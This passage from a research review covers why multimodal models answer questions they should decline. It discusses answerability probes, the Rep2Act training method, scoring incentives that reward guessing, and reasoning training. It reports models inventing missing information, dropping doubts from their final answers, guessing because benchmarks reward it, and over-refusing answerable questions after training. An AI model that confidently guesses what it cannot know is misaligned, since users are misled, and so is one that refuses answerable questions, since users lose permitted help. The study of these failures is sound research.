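He and Chen then looked for information about answerability inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. At each layer, the model represents the end of the prompt as a long list of numbers, h, just before it starts to reply. The probe works as follows:

1. Run the 1,226 training questions through the unmodified model and record h for each.
2. Average h over the answerable questions to get μ_A, and over the unanswerable ones to get μ_U.
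3. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction d = (μ_A − μ_U) ÷ ‖μ_A − μ_U‖.
4. Score a new question by how far it lies along d from the midpoint c of the two averages: z = (h − c) · d ÷ σ, where σ is the spread of the training scores.

A positive score means the probe classifies the question as answerable. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, let μ_A = (4, 1) and μ_U = (1, 5). Then d = (0.6, −0.8) and c = (2.5, 3). A new question at h = (3, 2) scores 0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.8) × (−1) = 1.1 before division by σ, so the probe would classify it as answerable.

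He and Chen found one direction using the direct prompt and another using the judgement prompt. They then tested whether the judgement direction also worked on activations from the direct prompt. The AUROC scores are for the 326 development questions:

| Model and layer | Judgement prompt, judgement direction | Direct prompt, judgement direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, layer 31 | 0.920 | 0.900 |
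| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer 22 | 0.945 | 0.940 |

The direction separates answerable from unanswerable questions almost as well when the model isn't prompted to judge them. The information is therefore present before the model starts answering a question it should have declined.

### What a probe can and cannot prove

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can recover the labels from the activations, but not that the model uses this information. The activations may encode how small or hidden an object is rather than whether the question is answerable, since size and visibility would predict the labels in VAD-R well.

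The wording of the question may also contribute. He and Chen's leakage test used 300 questions, while the direction came from 1,226. A filter that keeps questions a classifier gets wrong can also leave an opposite pattern that the next classifier can learn. Training a question-only probe on the same 1,226 questions would be a fairer control.

The idea that models encode whether a question is answerable but answer it anyway comes from work on text, including *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* by Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023). To find out whether a model uses a direction that encodes answerability, researchers have to change the direction and see whether the replies change. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) did this in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, using two language models that answered questions about a passage. Adding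 a large enough multiple of the direction made the models abstain 96% of the time, and removing it made them answer even when the passage lacked the answer. But Lavi and colleagues had chosen the direction that most increased the probability of the first piece of the word "unanswerable", so it may partly control whether the models produce that word.

He and Chen report no such test. In their closest experiment, they trained the 3B model so that its score along the direction under the direct prompt matched the original model's score under the judgement prompt. Accuracy at choosing between answering and abstaining was 77.3%, compared with 76.7% for the same training without this matching, a difference of two questions. The direction may have little influence on the reply, or there may have been little to correct, since the scores already separated answerable from unanswerable questions under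 both prompts.

### Training the model to decide first

He and Chen's remedy, Rep2Act (representation-to-action), makes the model write A for answerable or U for unanswerable before it writes its reasoning and then its reply. Two estimates determine the letter, one from a classifier on the activations of the later layers and the other from the model's own scores for the two letters, v_A and v_U. The 3B version weights the estimates equally, while the 7B version gives the classifier's only 15% of the weight.

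The training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The language-modelling loss trains the model to reproduce reference responses.
- The routing loss trains the classifier to predict the right letter.
- The margin loss is max(0, 1 − s(v_A − v_U)), where s is 1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones. If v_A is 2.0 and v_U is 2.4 for an unanswerable question, the letter is already right, but the loss is still 0.6 because the lead is less than 1.
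- The contrastive loss requires the reference reasoning and reply to be more likely after the right letter than after the wrong one. This discourages the model from choosing U and then answering.

The training data included the 1,226 VAD-R questions, 1,703 answerable questions from ScienceQA and 1,703 unanswerable ones from VizWiz. The table compares Rep2Act with ordinary fine-tuning for the 3B model. Action accuracy is the share of all questions on which the model correctly chose whether to answer or abstain, even if its answer was wrong.

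| Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VAD-R | Action accuracy | Answerable: answered | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.7% | 100.0% | 13.3% |
| Fine-tuned on short replies | 63.0% | 98.0% | 28.0% |
| Fine-tuned on detailed replies | 77.7% | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| Rep2Act | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.0% |

The 7B model improved from 59.3% to 88.7%. For the 3B model, ordinary fine-tuning on replies that explain what is missing accounts for 21 of the 30 points gained. Rep2Act without the margin and contrastive losses reached 73.0%, and adding either loss alone raised this to about 78%, so the rest of the gain required both.

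Removing the classifier on the internal activations at test time lowered accuracy at choosing the letter only from 87.3% to 86.3% for the 3B model and didn't change it for the 7B model. Rep2Act's success is therefore only weak evidence that it brings out a signal the model already had, since training the model to write the right letter may be enough to produce that success.

The 3B model now refuses to answer 13% of VAD-R's answerable questions, up from none. Its scores on three ordinary tests (POPE, GQA and TextVQA) fell by less than half a point.

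He and Chen also tried the method from *The First to Know*, which runs a classifier on the model's scores for the first token of its reply. If the classifier flags a question, the reply must begin "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because", and the model completes the sentence. With the 3B model, the method chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.3% of the time. But only 26.0% of the replies gave a correct answer or a correct reason for abstaining, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model. For the billboard question, the reply said there was no billboard in the image, while the Rep2Act reply explained that the sign was too distant and out of focus to read.

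### Weak transfer to other datasets

On UNK-VQA, Rep2Act raised the 3B model's action accuracy from 50.6% to 55.4%, and on TUBench from 53.3% to 56.8%. He and Chen also report the average of the accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions. Together, the two figures imply how often the model abstained on each kind:

| Dataset | Rep2Act training | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: abstained | Difference |
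|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-R | Before | 13% | 0% | 13 points |
| VAD-R | After | 86% | 13% | 73 points |
| UNK-VQA | Before | 19% | 13% | 6 points |
| UNK-VQA | After | 78% | 71% | 7 points |
| TUBench | Before | 9% | 4% | 5 points |
| TUBench | After | 22% | 10% | 12 points |

On UNK-VQA, the trained model abstained on most answerable questions as well as most unanswerable ones, and it was no better at telling them apart than before training. Its accuracy rose mainly because most of the questions are unanswerable. On TUBench, it became somewhat better at telling the two apart but still answered most of the unanswerable questions.

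He and Chen highlight a better result, which used TUBench's own prompts. Rep2Act's average F1 score for unanswerable questions was 53.3%, compared with 29.6% for the untrained model and 52.2% for GPT-4o. But calling every question unanswerable would give an F1 score of 65%, and GPT-4o had higher overall accuracy than Rep2Act (66.7% versus 64.9%).

### Image dependence and first-token signals

On UNK-VQA, Kim and colleagues found almost no usable signal in InstructBLIP of whether a question was answerable. Covering the part of the image that a question was about lowered the model's confidence, but the size of the drop did not separate answerable from unanswerable questions. For example, covering the billboard could lower the model's confidence in its guess at the number, even though the number was never legible.

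Their probes did little better, with AUROC scores of 0.52 for the module that passes image features to the language model, 0.51 for the question's representation and 0.53 for both. He and Chen found their signal in the later layers of the language model, after it had combined the image and the question. Kim and colleagues didn't test those layers, so their result doesn't rule out a signal there. But He and Chen's classifiers, when trained on VAD-R and applied to UNK-VQA, reached an AUROC of only 0.56 with the first-token method and 0.58 with Rep2Act. Training a late-layer probe on UNK-VQA itself would show whether the information is absent or takes a different form, though the dataset's uncertain labels would limit the probe's score.

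The earlier first-token results came from VizWiz, where a classifier using LLaVA-7B's first-token scores reached an AUROC of 0.90, with or without a hint in the prompt that the question might be unanswerable. The model's own replies reached only 0.61 to 0.75, depending on the prompt. *The First to Know* reports that the signal weakens over the next few tokens and suggests that the model "fools itself" as it writes. A simpler possibility is that later tokens depend more on the words already written.

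Most of that signal doesn't require an LMM. Classifiers trained on CLIP's representations scored 0.80 from the image alone, 0.72 from the question alone and 0.86 from both. Evidently, blur in the photograph and the kind of question are often enough to predict the label. *The First to Know* acknowledges this bias and recommends pairing an answerable and an unanswerable question about the same image.

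### One general signal or several

The results are better explained by several signals, each tied to particular kinds of missing evidence, than by one general sense of answerability that models fail to express. The best evidence for a more general signal comes from *TRAPSBench*, which trained probes on one set of simulated videos and tested them on another. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, and it stayed about the same when the only unanswerable videos included were those the model had answered anyway. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best of 37 layers for each pair of training and test sets.

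Changing the model's activations gave more mixed results. With a prompt that allowed abstention, adding directions from the group that included videos with a hidden outcome made Qwen3-VL-8B abstain on 75% of answerable videos from other sets. Directions from the group that included clips that stopped too early made it abstain on only 15%, although they worked well on their own kind of video. This agrees with *Dr. No*'s conclusion that controlling abstention depends on why a question is unanswerable. Under the ordinary prompt, adding the directions made Qwen3-VL-8B abstain on only 1% of answerable videos, possibly because something kept the signal from affecting the reply. LLaVA-Video showed no sign of this and abstained on about 50% under either prompt.

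Text-only experiments show a similar pattern. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six open models. The probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97) and between two sets of passages that lacked the answer (0.77 to 0.90). Between mathematics and passages, AUROC ranged from 0.17 to 0.94, depending on the model, the datasets and the layer.

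With randomly shuffled labels, the probes scored no better than chance, so they were not finding patterns in noise. But on questions to which nobody knows the answer, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.94. A probe trained on one set of such questions scored about 0.995 on new questions from that set, but only 0.46 to 0.57 on mathematics problems with missing information.

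## Why examples, instructions and training help in some experiments and not in others

A remedy that works well in one experiment often fails in another. The table gives one or two results from each group of experiments, showing how much the remedy raised abstention and how it affected responses to answerable questions.

| Test and model | Fault | Format | Abstention offered | Remedy | Abstention recall | Answerable questions |
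|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDIUC, IDEFICS-9B | Question unrelated to the picture | Free text with a keyword | Only in the examples | 32 examples instead of 4 | 27% → 86% | Refused: 12% → 19% |
| UNK-VQA, LLaVA-1.6 Mistral-7B | Altered question or image | Multiple choice | Yes | Abstention instruction | 33% → 94% | Correct: 38% → 6% |
| GQA-Inpaint, Qwen3-VL-30B | Object removed | Free text | In the instruction | Instruction to check for the object | 37% → 83% | Correct: 96% → 89% |
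| MM-UPD, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Options or image don't fit | Multiple choice | Yes | Refusal training | 55% → 88% | Net loss: 1.9 points |
| CharXiv, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Chart missing | Not specified | Not specified | Training with images removed | 13% → 91% | Not reported |
| MM-AQA exams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evidence damaged | Multiple choice | In the instruction | Instruction to assess the evidence first | 1% → 63% | Correct: 61% → 64% |
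| MM-AQA documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evidence damaged | Free text | In the instruction | The same instruction | 17% → 83% | Correct: 67% → 46% |
| MoHoBench, InternVL3-8B | Context missing, false premise, vague or subjective | Free text | No | Fine-tuning on refusals | 27% → 90% | No matching questions |
| VAD-R, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Detail hidden or too small | Free text | No | Rep2Act training | 13% → 86% | Refused: 0% → 13% |
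| UNK-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Altered question or image | Free text | No | The same training | 19% → 78% | Refused: 13% → 71% |

The response format doesn't explain why some remedies lowered accuracy on answerable questions more than others. Both MM-UPD and UNK-VQA were tested with multiple-choice questions that included an abstention option, but the gain in abstention came with a small loss of accuracy on MM-UPD and a severe one on UNK-VQA. The type of remedy doesn't explain the difference either. The instruction that Madhusudhan and colleagues gave Claude didn't lower accuracy on the exams but lowered it a lot on the documents, and He and Chen's training method worked on VAD-R but not on UNK-VQA.

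It is more useful to compare how much each remedy reduced good and bad answers, because a remedy that only made a model refuse more questions at random would reduce both by the same proportion. On GQA-Inpaint, the instruction to check for the object left 93% as many correct answers as before, but only 27% as many answers about removed objects. On UNK-VQA, LLaVA kept 16% of its correct answers and 9% of its answers to unanswerable questions. After Rep2Act training, 33% of all answers to answerable questions and 27% of answers to unanswerable ones remained on UNK-VQA, which is close to the result of refusing at random.

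Examples, instructions and training therefore seem to help most when the model can already tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A model might fail to distinguish them, or fail to act on the difference, for several reasons.

### What examples teach

Examples may teach a model how to phrase an abstention, and how often to abstain, without teaching it to recognise missing evidence. In *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) borrow the distinction between task recognition and task learning from research on language models. In task recognition, the examples show the model which familiar task to perform, such as writing a caption. In task learning, they supply a rule that is new to the model. One of their tests shows clocks labelled with the product of the two numbers the hands point to, a rule that a model can work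 out only by looking at the example clocks. They built 867 items of this kind because a model can improve on ordinary tests just by copying the style of the example answers, and they report that the new tasks were hard for current LMMs.

The text of an example answered "unanswerable" shows the model that this reply is acceptable, and the text of several examples suggests how common it is. But the model has to compare each example's question with its picture to learn why the reply was right.

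Many LMMs appear to make little use of the pictures in their examples. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) tested seven models with four to nine billion parameters on captioning. They replaced the example images with black ones and kept the captions. Most models did about as well as before, and the two InstructBLIP models improved on two of the three datasets. This result probably understates the value of example images in general, because the original example images resembled the new one, so their captions alone were good hints about what to write.

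Examples can also lower accuracy when their format is unfamiliar to the model. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, gave LLaVA-CoT, a model trained to write out its reasoning, examples that contained only answers. Its accuracy on science questions fell from 91.5% with one example to 84.8% with eight. When the examples also contained reasoning in the model's usual format, accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 90.5%. In another experiment, the examples came from a different dataset than the questions, and adding more of them brought little or no improvement. One reason was formatting, since a correct two-word answer was marked wrong when the reference answer was one word.

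This account fits the few-shot results on UNK-VQA well. OpenFlamingo's score rose to almost exactly what it would have earned by always abstaining, and Otter mostly stopped using the permitted words. The account may also explain why the instruction-tuned version of IDEFICS-9B caught fewer absurd questions than the base version at every number of examples. dos Santos and colleagues found that instruction tuning made a later model, Idefics2, better without examples but about 20 points worse on a standard caption score with many examples. They infer that instruction tuning can reduce a model's reliance on examples.

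The TDIUC gains in *Beyond Task Performance* are harder to attribute to one cause. IDEFICS-9B became better at separating absurd questions from genuine ones, but it may have relied on the wording of the questions. An experiment could test this by blacking out the example images and checking whether the gain remains.

The strongest evidence against the account comes from larger models. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited pictures so that the right answer differed from the usual one. One shows a peacock with three legs, and models often answer "2" when asked to count them. The examples showed other animals with correct counts, and each answer appeared equally often. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on edited pictures across five tasks, but only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples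 had taught only the answer format, both kinds of picture should have benefited about equally.

Part of this gain may still come from learning how common edited pictures are. The prompts contained edited and ordinary examples in equal numbers where possible, which could make a model too likely to give unusual answers. The leg-counting result is consistent with this, since Qwen3-VL-235B gained 29.4 points on edited pictures and lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. But it lost nothing on ordinary pictures in the other four tasks.

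Model size may explain why these findings differ. The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL gained less, and Wang, Wu and colleagues found that shuffling the example answers made little difference to small models. The open models in the few-shot tests on UNK-VQA had about seven billion parameters, so those results may reflect the models' small size more than few-shot prompting in general. Even a large model might gain less on unanswerable questions, though. Examples can direct a model towards the peacock's third leg because it is visible, but no part of the beach photograph shows that a child is missing.

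### Scoring that rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models guess because developers train and select them with scores that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

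A penalty of c points for a wrong answer changes the average to:

p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). Suppose a model can barely read a distant billboard, and its best reading has a 60% chance of being right:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Confidence needed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Above 0% | Answer |
| 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Above 50% | Answer |
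| 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Above 75% | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the required confidence t and penalise mistakes by t ÷ (1 − t) points. This is the same rule, solved for the penalty. They want established tests to adopt it, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect when many others reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but might still have rated an abstention below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

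Their argument is about answers the model is unsure of, but it can be extended to questions that have no answer. Let q be the chance that the question can be answered from the image, and r the chance that the model's answer is right when the question is answerable. Answering then scores qr points on average. If a test also gives a point for abstaining on an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 − q on average. With q = 0.5 and r = 0.6, abstaining scores higher than answering (0.5 against 0.3), even without a penalty for mistakes. But if every question in a test has an answer, q is 1 and abstaining scores nothing. Training only on such tests therefore does not reward a model for learning to check whether a question is answerable.

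Human ratings can create a similar incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that reward models trained on their judgements learn to score such answers higher. In *TRAPSBench*, a simple invitation to abstain had a large effect. This also fits the incentive account, since it suggests that models could often detect the problem but answered by default.

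Base models are the hardest case for this account. OpenFlamingo and the base version of IDEFICS-9B learned mainly by predicting text, without rewards for correct answers, yet they also rarely abstained unless the prompt included examples of abstention. Kalai and colleagues explain base models' errors separately. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This explains gaps in knowledge better than answers about a child who isn't in the picture.

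Some newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, also refuse too often when asked about satellite images. If scoring incentives control whether models abstain, then either the developers of these models changed those incentives or the invitation to answer "insufficient evidence" had an unusually strong effect.

### Reasoning training and abstention

AbstentionBench tests the effect of training more directly, although only for text. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from, so each pair shared the same architecture and early training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average.

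Abstention fell with reasoning training even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of a problem, which removed the numbers needed for the answer. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason raised its accuracy on solvable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer.

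They also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example replies and then on preferences raised abstention for most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, lowered it, as the incentive account predicts. The rise during preference training fits that account less well, because a preference for confident answers should have lowered abstention at that stage.

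These findings carry over to LMMs only in part. In PVFH-Bench, reasoning made all five LMMs worse at rejecting questions about the position of an absent object. But asking LLaVA-OneVision-7B to think step by step greatly improved its score on missing answers in MM-UPD, and the results in TRAPSBench were mixed. Madhusudhan and colleagues write that their results corroborate AbstentionBench on reasoning training and model size. But they only prompted models to reason step by step, and their three models came from different families, so their experiment couldn't isolate either factor.

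Reasoning training also does not always reduce abstention. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 during training for admitting that images were missing, and GPT-5 answered far fewer questions about missing charts than o3 did. The drop in abstention reported in AbstentionBench may therefore come more from what the training rewarded than from reasoning itself.

### The mix of questions in the training data

A model might also fail to abstain because its training data contain few questions that it should decline. The best evidence again comes from Tülu 3, where fine-tuning on example replies raised abstention on most kinds of question but sharply lowered it on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. Kirichenko and colleagues tentatively attribute the drop to a shortage of such questions in the training data. They didn't add more and retrain the model, so this explanation is plausible but untested.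 Questions with missing context are the closest match in AbstentionBench to questions about a photograph that lacks the necessary evidence.

He and Chen suggest a similar cause for LMMs, which is that ordinary training overwhelmingly rewards producing an answer. Training can also be skewed the other way. When Kim, Jang and Kim left fully answerable questions out of InternVL3-2B's training, the model lost much of its accuracy on them.

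But a balanced mix isn't enough. He and Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four ways, always with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They changed only how the example replies were written:

| Example replies | Answerable: answered | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 98.0% | 28.0% |
| Short, with reasoning | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Detailed | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 88.0% | 65.3% |

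Adding reasoning to the short replies raised abstention by 45 points but lowered answers to answerable questions by 17 points. The share of unanswerable questions was the same, so it can't explain this difference. A short refusal such as "I cannot answer" may give the model little information about what was missing, while reasoning about the picture may give it more to learn from. That would also explain why reasoning added almost nothing to the detailed replies, which already described the missing evidence.

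The source of the questions can matter as much as their number. In the data added for Rep2Act, a model could separate many answerable questions from unanswerable ones by learning to distinguish ScienceQA's school diagrams from VizWiz's blurred phone photographs. He and Chen reduced this risk by not training the model to predict the answer-or-abstain letter on the added questions, but they still trained the model on the replies to them. This may have contributed to the method's weak results on UNK-VQA, where image quality does little to predict whether a question is answerable.

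### Whether the evidence is lost before the decision

Better incentives and training data would help little if the image encoder discarded the relevant detail, or if the language model's learned associations overrode it. Perception clearly limits some results. When Wang, Wu and colleagues tested models on images of 8 to 16 simple shapes, examples didn't reliably improve the counts and sometimes made them worse. A model that can't count 15 shapes would also have difficulty identifying a flock too dense to count.

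Expectations can also override evidence the model has received. In the peacock experiment, Wang, Wu and colleagues identified the parts of the image representation that carried the usual answer, such as those a decoding tool translated as "peacock", and blocked the model from using them. Without any examples, this raised Gemma-4-31B's leg-counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of random parts worked less well. The model had therefore received evidence for the right count in many of the cases it originally got wrong.

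The same seems to be true of many unanswerable questions. On VAD-R, He and Chen's probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, even when the model went on to answer both. In text-only research, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that large reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain.

Models can fail to abstain when no image is attached, which is the clearest counterexample to the idea that the failure comes from visual evidence lost in the encoder. Even Gemma-4-31B, which could detect that the pictures were missing, answered almost all of the counting questions. In AbstentionBench, where the questions contain only text, models also answered many that they should have declined.

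Lost evidence is still a better explanation for the UNK-VQA results, where neither confidence nor the probes tested so far reliably separated answerable from unanswerable questions. If the model has no usable signal, an instruction or further training can only change how often it refuses, which is roughly what happened. The dataset's uncertain labels may be part of the cause, and carefully relabeling the questions by hand would show how many of them people can reliably tell apart.
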